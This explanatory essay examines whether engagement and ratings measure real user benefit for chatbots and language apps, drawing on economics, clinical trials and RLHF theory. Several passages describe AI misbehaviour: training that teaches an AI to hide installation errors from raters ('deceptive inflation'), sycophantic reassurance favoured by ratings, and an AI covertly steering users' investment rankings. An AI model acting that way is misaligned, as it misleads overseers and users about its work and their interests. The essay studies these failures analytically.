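# Engagement and Satisfaction as Measures of User Benefit When Correct Answers Are Hard to Verify

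## Engagement, satisfaction, benefit and what makes an answer checkable

Companies that run AI products commonly judge them by how much people use them and how highly people rate them. Both are proxy metrics, meaning they are easy to measure and stand in for something harder to measure, in this case whether the product benefited its users. How well they work as proxies depends heavily on what people ask. Users can check their answers to a language exercise against an answer key, but there is usually no key for questions about health, money or a marriage, and users may rate the answer and act on it without ever learning whether it was right.

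Suppose two people press a thumbs-up button. One has just finished a Spanish drill in a language app, which marked nine of ten sentences correct. The other has sent a photo of a mole to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the chatbot has replied that the mole looks harmless. The learner had seen the corrections before clicking, but the other user knew only that the reply was quick, clear and reassuring. The database records both clicks the same way, so the second counts as a success even if the mole is a melanoma.

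Engagement is what people do with a product, measured by visits, time spent, messages sent, consecutive days of use and next-day returns. The company's servers log it for every user as it happens. Satisfaction is what people say about a product or an answer, through thumbs up or down, stars, survey scores or a choice between two answers. This feedback often comes within seconds of reading, and only from those who choose to respond. User benefit is the change the product causes in the user's skill, health, money or well-being, compared with not using it. Nobody logs benefit by default, so someone has to measure it separately, for example with a language test after three months or a check of the patient's records after three years.

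The words "compared with not using it" matter in that definition because a user can improve without benefiting. Suppose a learner's Spanish test score rises from 40 out of 100 in January to 55 in April while she uses an app. If she would have reached 50 in the evening class she dropped for the app, the benefit is 5 points, not 15. If she would have reached 60 in the class, the app has left her 5 points worse off, even though she improved, enjoyed it and used it every day. No one can observe the same person both with and without the app, so estimating benefit requires a comparison group, preferably one formed at random. Counts of visits or stars are appealing in large part because they don't require one.

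### Four questions about verification

An answer is checkable if the user can tell whether it is correct, with acceptable effort and expense, before rating it or acting on it. Answers fail this test for different reasons, so it helps to ask separately whether a right answer exists, who knows it, when the user finds out, and whether anyone can trace the result to the advice.

| | Does a right answer exist? | Who knows it? | When does the user find out? | Can anyone trace the result to the advice? |
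|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish drill | Yes, a short list of acceptable translations | The app's makers, who wrote the key | At once | Yes for the sentence, hardly for fluency |
| Tax sum | Yes, given the facts and the rules | An accountant, the tax office, or a patient user | In minutes by redoing it, or years later in an audit | Usually, since the error sits on one line of one return |
| Is this mole harmless? | Yes | A pathologist after a biopsy; a dermatologist with less certainty | In weeks after seeing a doctor; otherwise in years, or never | In part: a late diagnosis points back to the advice, but the user might have waited anyway |
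| Which pension plan? | Not a single one | Nobody, at the time of choosing | In decades, if ever | Barely, because markets, wages and later choices all intervene |

The drill is a closed-domain task, with a fixed set of right answers written in advance. The pension choice is an open-domain question with no answer key, and the best answer depends on the person and may become clear only later. Some pension advice is still plainly bad, since few people who can afford to contribute gain by turning down an employer's matching payments. The mole fits neither description well, because it has a right answer as definite as the drill's but the user cannot tell what it is. Much of the advice treated as open-ended is probably like this. The difference matters for measurement because a panel of dermatologists could score a thousand answers about moles, but no panel could score a thousand pension choices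 in the same way.

When there is no right answer to score against, an AI's influence on users' decisions can go unnoticed in their ratings of it. In an experiment on investment advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks for which real market data supported several defensible orders. Each participant then talked to an AI that argued for a ranking chosen beforehand, regardless of the participant's own, and ranked the stocks again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's demographic profile and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Yet participants' ratings did not detectably change on any of seven measures, which included response quality, perceived correctness, trust and willingness to return. A study of this size could miss a small shift in ratings. The AI's ranking also had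 no special merit, so moving towards it counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

How checkable an answer is also depends on who is asking and how much effort checking takes them. An accountant can check a tax answer in a minute that would take a shop worker an afternoon. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false AI output, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies tend to conflate. A person may doubt an answer and still rely on it, or check it and miss the error. The reviewers found that citing sources and leaving inconsistencies visible were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation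 may only make it feel complete. They conclude that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are "not sufficient proxies for appropriate reliance".

Economists studied a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. A buyer can inspect the cut of a dress in the shop but has to eat tinned fish to judge its taste. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use without paying for more information. A service with such qualities is called a credence good. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers whether or not it was diseased, so the patient cannot tell from the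 recovery which was the case.

One chatbot answer can have all of these qualities at once. The user sees its speed, tone and clarity immediately. They find out at dinner whether its recipe works, but they may never find out whether its reassurance about a mole was sound. A rating given immediately can reflect the answer's speed and tone, but it comes too early to reflect how the recipe turned out. Any date the company might choose for a rating could be too early to reflect whether the reassurance about the mole was sound.

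Every answer in a closed-domain task such as a language drill may be checkable, even when the learning it should produce is not visible. A learner can answer correctly because the sentences were easy, because the app offered four words to choose from, or because the same sentence came up yesterday. Scores inside a language app such as Duolingo are therefore not enough to measure a learner's Spanish, which requires a test that the app did not set. Such tests exist and are fairly cheap, which makes learning easier to check here than benefit is for questions about moles or pensions.

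### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

Health questions are now an ordinary use of chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% ask AI tools about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US adults had volunteered to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects.

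The evidence on financial advice is thinner. Rahman and colleagues report that more than 200 million people ask generative AI for financial advice each month. They also cite a finding by the personal finance company NerdWallet that nearly a third of Americans who followed such advice said it had hurt their finances, and that one in five had acted immediately without asking a follow-up question. The "nearly a third" figure is hard to interpret because those respondents had to trace a loss to a piece of advice, which is difficult for most investments, and others may have lost money without realizing the advice was the cause.

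Estimates of trust vary with how the question is asked. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, in which 66.9% said they trusted LLMs at least somewhat on health, though only 18.0% said "very much". The share with at least some trust was 69.0% for legal matters and 37.6% for personal relationships. The survey did not ask about money, and its online panel used AI more than the country at large. In a Gallup poll of American adults who had recently asked AI about health, reported by PBS, about a third trusted the accuracy of the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Part of the gap probably comes from the scales, since Gallup's respondents could take a neutral position, whereas the British respondents had four options running from "not at all" to "very much".

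The gap between finding an answer helpful and thinking it accurate matters more for interpreting satisfaction scores. Of the health users in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% did not find it helpful. An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked chatbot health users in October 2025 about separate qualities of the information. In that survey, 48% rated it highly convenient and 41% very easy to understand, but only 18% rated it highly accurate. Among people who get health information from health care providers, 65% rated that information highly accurate. The two surveys define users differently and were conducted eight months apart, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, people who call an answer helpful seem to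 be crediting it for much besides accuracy, and much of that is what they can see for themselves.

Frequent users rate chatbot answers more highly. In the Pew Research Center survey, 45% of those who often get health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. KFF found a similar pattern in confidence, with 69% of monthly users believing they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of everyone else. Regular users may have learned from experience that the answers hold up, or people who trust the answers may come back more, in which case a high return rate reflects trust and is not evidence of accuracy. One-off surveys cannot separate these explanations, and a company that treats return visits as evidence of quality is assuming the first.

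Not many users check the answers either. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites an earlier KFF poll, published in March 2026, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. The Rutgers University researchers found that users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations with ChatGPT and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some will have checked elsewhere, which the logs would not show. Even so, most ratings and return visits on these subjects probably come from people who have not checked the answers.

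### Three uses of a proxy metric

The harm a weak proxy does depends on what a company uses it for. The mildest use is reporting. For instance, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents data in which users turn to ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider variety of tasks. The data are unobjectionable as a description of use, though a reader who takes them as a description of benefit may be misled. Even then, reporting a number doesn't change the product, at least until a manager makes that number a target.

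Companies also use proxies to choose between versions of a product. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour, such as how many return the next day. Random assignment lets the company determine whether the new version caused extra visits, but not whether those visits benefited users. A change can win the test because it makes answers more useful, or because it ends every answer with a question that users feel obliged to reply to. A company that runs hundreds of tests and always keeps the winner accumulates both kinds of change.

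A proxy comes under the most pressure when it is used as a reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. An A/B test compares a few versions that people designed. Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to the model, each in whatever direction raises the score, so it can produce habits that no designer proposed. Suppose that users prefer to hear that a mole is harmless and cannot tell sound reassurances from unsound ones. Training on their ratings will then favour reassurance in general. This is an example of sycophancy, the broader tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Formal models support the idea that this kind of pressure makes a measure diverge from its target, but only under certain conditions.

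Developers do not always need such a proxy. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits this kind of training with gains in both fields and adds that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They base this on tests in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

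That claim is about research and does not show that chatbots give poor advice on moles or pensions, but the training problem applies to them too. Without an automatic check on the answer, a developer has to find some other score, and ratings and return visits are easy to collect in large numbers. For a Spanish drill, the developer can use the answer key instead. The equivalent for moles would be biopsy results, which users have little reason to send to the company that runs the chatbot.

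## Theory of when a stand-in measure tracks what it stands for

The main case for judging products by engagement and satisfaction is that people usually know their own interests better than a company does, and they can stop using a product that does nothing for them. Someone who opens a chatbot every morning has chosen it over other uses of her time. Economists call the preferences they infer from such choices revealed preferences. The alternative is for the company to decide what is good for its users, and it would often decide badly. Nobody is better placed than the user to say whether a draft email sounds like her or whether an explanation made sense.

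To conclude from a user's return that a product helped her, we have to assume that she noticed how good the answers were, that she noticed before the company recorded her choice, and that she connected the results with the product.

Whether a user notices that an answer is wrong depends on how easily she can check it. When she can't tell, other people sometimes can, such as a journalist who tests a chatbot's medical advice or a doctor who contradicts it. Over time this gives the product a reputation, which helps people choose between products. Reputation is much less useful to a company trying to learn which of two versions of its own chatbot gives better advice, because both versions have the same name.

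Timing matters because companies act on early data. A user who learns in March that the advice she took in January was bad may well leave. By then the company has counted her January visits in favour of the version that gave the advice, and may have built several later versions on it.

It is hard to tell whether a product helped when the problem would have gone away by itself. Most colds clear up within a week or two whatever people take for them, so a chatbot that recommends a useless remedy will usually get credit for a cure. Users can also blame good advice for a bad result, as when sensible investment advice comes just before a market crash. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

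Even if all these assumptions hold and useless products lose their users, we can conclude only that a product that keeps its users is probably doing some good. A company running an A/B test needs to know whether the version with 2% more return visits does more good than the other, and the argument doesn't establish that.

### A small model of a rating

A few lines of algebra show how much depends on whether users can see correctness. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let C be how correct an answer is and P how pleasant it is to read, each scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and let r be the correlation between them. A user's rating is

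R = vC + P

where v is how strongly correctness shows in the rating. For a marked Spanish drill v might be around 1, because the learner sees the corrections. For the mole it might be 0.1, because only a glaring error would show.

The covariance of R with C is v + r, and the variance of R is v² + 2vr + 1. The correlation between rating and correctness is therefore

(v + r) / √(v² + 2vr + 1)

Suppose correct answers are slightly less pleasant on average (r = −0.3). This could happen with moles if the correct reply is often "a photo isn't enough, see a doctor". The correlation between ratings and correctness is then 0.59 when v = 1, so ratings are a decent guide, but −0.21 when v = 0.1, so higher-rated answers tend to be less correct. The sign changes at v = 0.3, where the effect of visible correctness on ratings exactly offsets the effect of unpleasantness.

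Suppose a company generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. If C and P are normally distributed, the top rating will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and expected correctness will change by 2.5 times the correlation. That is a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations for the drill and a loss of about 0.5 for the mole, so for the mole the company would do better to pick an answer at random.

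| How strongly correctness shows | Correct answers less pleasant (r = −0.3) | No relation (r = 0) | Correct answers more pleasant (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| v = 0.3 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| v = 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

*Expected change in correctness, in standard deviations, from keeping the top-rated of 100 answers.*

The right-hand column is favorable for ratings. Even users who can barely judge correctness will pick out better answers if correct answers also tend to be the pleasant ones, which is plausible where the people or systems that know a subject well also explain it well. Showing that users can't check an answer is therefore not enough to dismiss their ratings. That also requires data on whether the qualities users like go along with correctness.

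Collecting more ratings does not help with this. Averaging a million ratings would remove any random error in individual ratings, but it would leave vC + P, which is how much people liked the answer.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats pleasantness as worthless in itself, but comfort can be what the user came for, and a clear answer that a patient follows may do more good than a better one that she ignores. It treats errors in both directions alike, although false reassurance about a melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. It also holds v and r fixed as the company selects more strongly. Training can create answers unlike any that users rated before, and pleasantness and correctness may be related differently in those answers. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that this can happen.

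### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

This last problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is not always true and leaves out how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

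The mildest kind of failure is regressional. If a score equals the goal plus random noise, then choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise, and the winners will be worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the team will probably beat one chosen at random, but it won't be the best team available. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, but it doesn't make a proxy harmful.

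Extremal failures occur when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the relation between the measure and its target was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking storm damage when the damage is greatest. Similarly, among a chatbot's ordinary answers, the warmer ones may also be more careful, but a company that keeps pushing for warmth could end up with flattery. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

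In a causal failure, someone raises the measure without improving what it stands for. For example, a teacher can change her pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Return visits to a chatbot may well reflect good answers when users come back on their own, but daily reminders from the company increase visits without improving the answers.

In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Supplement companies have a similar reason to fill the web with pages that chatbots will repeat, if users like the resulting answers.

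How bad the outcome gets depends partly on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. When the tail is long, a few answers score far above their true value, and heavy selection tends to pick those answers. The rating model above uses normal distributions, which have thin tails, so in this respect it probably makes ratings look more reliable than they are.

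Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects matter more the harder someone optimises the proxy. A rating is therefore a less reliable measure of benefit when developers train a model on it than when they only report it.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Goodhart's law concerns the measure itself, but economists have also studied what happens to unmeasured work when employers reward other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving test answers to her geography classes to improve her own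 performance rating.

In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. Attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so a bonus for the measured task encourages work on that task and draws attention away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any one task therefore weakens as the other tasks become harder to measure. The best bonus can be zero even when the measure of the rewarded task is perfectly accurate.

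Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder was courteous and attentive to detail. Suppose the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of that attention, and the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to attend only to punctuality, so the owner does best to pay the fixed fee alone. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom say is because quality is easier to specify and monitor there.

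The result depends on whether the tasks compete. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test scores helps with both. In a language app, much of what keeps learners coming back may also teach them something. The conflict looks sharper for health advice, because a reply that sends the user to a doctor may end the conversation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend two responses that do not require a better metric. An employer can weaken the incentive on whatever is easy to measure, or split jobs so that one worker handles the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another handles the rest under weak ones. For instance, a company could tie its language-drill team's bonuses to independent test scores and pay its health-advice team a flat salary. The analogy fits the people who build a chatbot better than the chatbot itself, because a chatbot does not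 hold back effort or agree to work for a fixed fee.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has been testing proxies against the outcomes they stand for for longer than any other field. Researchers often want to know whether a drug prevents deaths but would have to wait years to find out, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

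Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), proposed a strict rule for calling a measure a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, explains that the surrogate must therefore predict the outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it. If blood pressure is the surrogate, then once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure over time, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve the prediction of the outcome. Applied to chatbots, the rule would require that once someone knows an answer's rating, knowing which version of the model wrote it does not help them predict whether the answer helped the user. Ratings would fail this rule if one version earned the same ratings as another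 by being more charming and less accurate.

Few measures meet Prentice's requirement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews these methods for use in eye research, calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. But the requirement guards against a real danger, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed in the same year Prentice published it.

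People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, so it seemed reasonable that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave each patient one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed the beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. These two drugs had multiplied the death rate by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

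The trial had selected these patients because their heart rhythm, the surrogate, improved on the drugs. A doctor who judged the drugs by heart rhythm alone would have counted every patient as an early success. The patients' own experience would not have given much warning either. The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in fainting, angina, heart failure or several other non-fatal problems. The drugs increased deaths, but detecting this required a comparison group because heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway. The investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people.

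Some surrogates are reliable, even though the one in CAST failed. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Patients feel no immediate benefit from lowering it, but several trials had shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so this no longer had to be shown for each new blood pressure drug. Chatbot ratings could in principle be validated in a similar way, using past experiments that measured both ratings and benefit.

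Correlation across patients is not enough to show that a marker can stand in for the outcome when judging a treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, notes that candidate surrogates are usually acceptable at the level of individual patients but less often at the level of treatments, and quotes the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". One reason, given in *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, is that the marker may not lie on the path by which the disease causes harm. A treatment can also affect patients by routes that bypass the marker.

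The same gap can appear in product data. Within one version of a chatbot, highly rated answers may well be more accurate, because users catch some of the errors. But a company can't conclude from this that a new version with higher ratings is also more accurate. If the new version gained its ratings by praising users' questions, its accuracy could be the same or lower, even if higher-rated answers are still more accurate within each version.

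### Users who do not choose what they want

Engagement can mislead even when users know what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that what users do shows what they want.

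The user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's gains as the user's real interest. After each item, such as a post or a video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. While it does, each item is worth b, against a value W for whatever else she could be doing. There is also a probability p that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one whether or not the reflective self is done. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The average session then contains

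1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term counts the items she wanted and the second the extra ones she was drawn into. Her expected net gain is

(b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

because each wanted item brings b − W and each extra one costs her W in lost time.

When b = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a user facing no moreishness (p = 0) sees two items on average and gains 4 units. At p = 0.5 she sees three items and gains 3, and at p = 0.8 she sees six and gains nothing. Above p = 0.8, her reflective self foresees a loss and stops visiting. As p rose, the platform would see sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is all the platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero gain. The model assumes that she forecasts her own behaviour accurately. A user who underestimated the moreishness could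 keep visiting at a loss.

Moreishness is not always bad, since people may also value the content that hooks them. When value and moreishness increase together, engagement and benefit can both rise for a while before they diverge. Engagement can also mislead when users are not impulsive, if one version takes longer to deliver less value. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads its advice over five messages would be similar. The paper proves that, in its model, these are the only two ways the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial.

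They also say that engagement is a nearly perfect guide when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. A set of Spanish drills of similar quality might come close to meeting these conditions. A general chatbot almost certainly does not meet the second, since it may answer questions about a mole, a pension and a marriage in one evening.

One remedy they suggest is to survey users about how happy they were with their time. This makes sense for chips, because the guest regrets eating them on reflection and will say so if asked. It does not help with the mole, because the user cannot tell by reflecting whether the reassurance was sound. Satisfaction scores can therefore correct some errors in engagement data, but mainly those that come from poor self-control.

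### Training on the judgement of people who see only part

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically show people pairs of chatbot outputs, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce more of what they chose. Earlier theory had shown that, with enough comparisons, this method recovers what the raters value, provided that they see everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when raters see only part of it.

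In this model, raters see part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose whatever looks better given that belief. Standard training then maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to them. For example, an AI installs software while a rater reads the log. If the AI runs the installation normally, a failure produces an error message, but the AI can also add a command that hides error messages. A clean log could then mean that the AI skipped the step or that it hid a failure. If the rater doesn't consider a hidden failure likely enough, training teaches the AI to hide errors.

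Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Formally, people overestimate the system's performance by more, on average, than they would overestimate the best possible system's, and they rate the system higher as a result. They also define an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the system gives up real performance to look as good as it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends her entire weekly hour with her adviser proving that she worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot that buries a simple answer under citations and caveats might be doing something similar.

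Their main theorem has three conditions: the facts fully determine what raters see, standard training produces a system that is not the best one, and the best one would not have earned the top score. When all three hold, the trained system must show at least one of these faults. The theorem generously assumes that raters weigh what they see fairly sensibly and never tire. Its assumption that the system sees everything the raters miss is less realistic. A system may see an error log that raters don't, but a chatbot looking at a photo of a mole has no access to the biopsy either. It can still learn to sound more certain than the photo allows, because raters reward how the answer looks.

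A developer who knew exactly what raters could see and what they believed about the rest could try to correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases where standard training had failed. The correction produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In other cases no correction can work, because two different sets of values would lead raters to make identical choices, and no amount of data can distinguish them. One solution, which they consider unrealistic, is for raters to know precisely how the system behaves overall. For example, a person who knew how often a chatbot's reassurances about moles were right could score them fairly without seeing any biopsy results.

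### Users who cannot see where an AI is reliable

Two models from 2026 consider how people use an AI whose quality varies from question to question, rather than how it is trained. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), users know roughly how good the AI is on average but not whether it is good at the question in front of them. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, where longer planks between pylons sag more. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but she still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Users likewise run into an AI's weak areas more often than a simple count of those areas would suggest.

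A user in this position has to accept or reject the AI as a whole, and will rationally adopt it once its average value to her is positive. Her continued use is therefore fair evidence about that average but almost no evidence about any single answer. Under Gans's formulas, if a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without the AI is worth 0, an AI with an average value of 0.5 still leaves her worse off on about 12% of her questions. When the average value is barely above 0, the figure is about 38%. She keeps coming back in both cases, and the visits that harmed her look the same in the data as the ones that helped.

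The remedy in the model is calibration, a signal of how reliable each answer is. When blind use of the AI is worth nothing on average, a user with a perfect signal would gain about 0.34 per question, because she could ignore the AI wherever it was weak. Without a signal, she has to learn from experience where the AI works, and Gans shows that this is slow when questions vary in many ways. She also has to find out eventually which answers were right, and for questions about moles and pensions she often won't.

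Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, also model the user's own checking. Their user receives advice from an AI, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts. She knows exactly how reliable the advice is. They ask whether her final decision gets better, not counting the effort she spent on it.

Advice never makes a decision maker's choices worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, but it can if there are three. For example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that it makes worse. Without advice, the decision maker would run further tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests would have told her something useful, and this loss can outweigh what the advice added. Wherever harmful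 advice is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and only later improves them.

The user in the treatment example has a good reason to be pleased. The advice saved her the trouble and expense of the tests, which can matter more to her than the decision being slightly worse. If she rates the whole experience, she will give the advice a high satisfaction score. Someone who cares about the patient's health and isn't paying for the tests would judge the advice differently.

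## Language drills and tutoring, where an independent test exists

Engagement is easiest to compare with benefit in education, because an outside examiner can give the same test to people who learned in different ways. Companies that build drill apps still base many daily decisions on measures they can collect faster, and experiments in schools and universities show how those measures can mislead.

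### What a drill app records

A drill app logs every answer a learner gives, whether it was right, how long the session took and whether she came back the next day. It also counts her streak of consecutive days of practice. Duolingo uses these records to choose her exercises too. In an interview for High Signal's *Duolingo and the Future of Personalized Education with AI*, Bozena Pajak, the company's vice-president of learning, described a model called Birdbrain that predicts from a learner's history how likely she is to get a new exercise right. Choosing exercises this way makes accuracy harder to interpret, because it may stay flat as her Spanish improves if the app also gives her harder sentences.

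More practice should mean more learning when the exercise is close to the goal. A learner who wants to remember that *la cuenta* means "the bill" practices exactly that when she recalls it in a drill. But recalling it is not much like asking for the bill in a noisy restaurant, so the number of drills she completes should track her vocabulary better than her ability to hold a conversation.

### Duolingo learners on outside tests

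Duolingo's claim to match classroom teaching rests partly on *Finishing half of B1 on Duolingo comparable to five university semesters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). B1 is the lower intermediate level on the European scale of language ability. The researchers recruited 340 adults who had reached the middle of B1 in the Spanish or French course, after a median of 203 hours on the app. All said they had started with little or no knowledge of the language and had learned it only on Duolingo. They took standardised reading and listening tests, and the researchers compared their scores with published results for American students at the end of their fifth university semester.

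| | Duolingo finishers | Fifth-semester students |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish reading | 6.25 | 5.26 |
| Spanish listening | 4.79 | 4.39 |
| French reading | 5.04 | 5.29 |
| French listening | 4.04 | 3.48 |

*Average scores on a ten-step scale. The difference in French reading is not statistically significant.*

Nobody randomly assigned learners to an app or a university, and the groups differed greatly. The Duolingo learners averaged about 40 years old, and 87% had a degree. The university students were around 20, and some had probably studied the language for years at school, which if anything makes the app's results more impressive.

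A bigger problem is that the study included only people who got that far. If nine in ten beginners had given up in the first week, the scores would be the same. The university figures have a milder version of this problem, since students who are bad at Spanish tend not to reach a fifth semester. The study is good evidence that a persistent adult can learn to read and understand a language on Duolingo, but it doesn't show what the app does for a typical person who downloads it. Six of its seven authors worked for Duolingo.

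Testing people before and after they use the app gives a better measure of change. Smith, Jiang and Peters (2024), in *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge*, followed 48 university students who studied Spanish on the app for three months, averaging about 27 hours in total. Their overall proficiency rose from 2.6 to 3.7 on a nine-level test made by another company, and they improved in speaking, writing, reading and listening. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking the tests a second time or from Spanish they heard elsewhere. Another 21 people started the study but dropped out or practised too little, and those who completed it received a $200 gift card. Two of the three authors worked for Duolingo.

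The students' opinions only partly matched their gains. They enjoyed the app and thought it was effective, but complained that it lacked speaking and pronunciation practice, even though some of their largest gains were in speaking.

Comparisons with classroom teaching show more even results. González-Fernández and de la Viña (2025), in *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation*, tested 337 Spanish speakers before and after 16 weeks of learning English, either on Duolingo or in a classroom. The Duolingo learners did better on general proficiency and on recognising words, while the classroom learners improved more in listening. Both groups made similar gains in producing words themselves.

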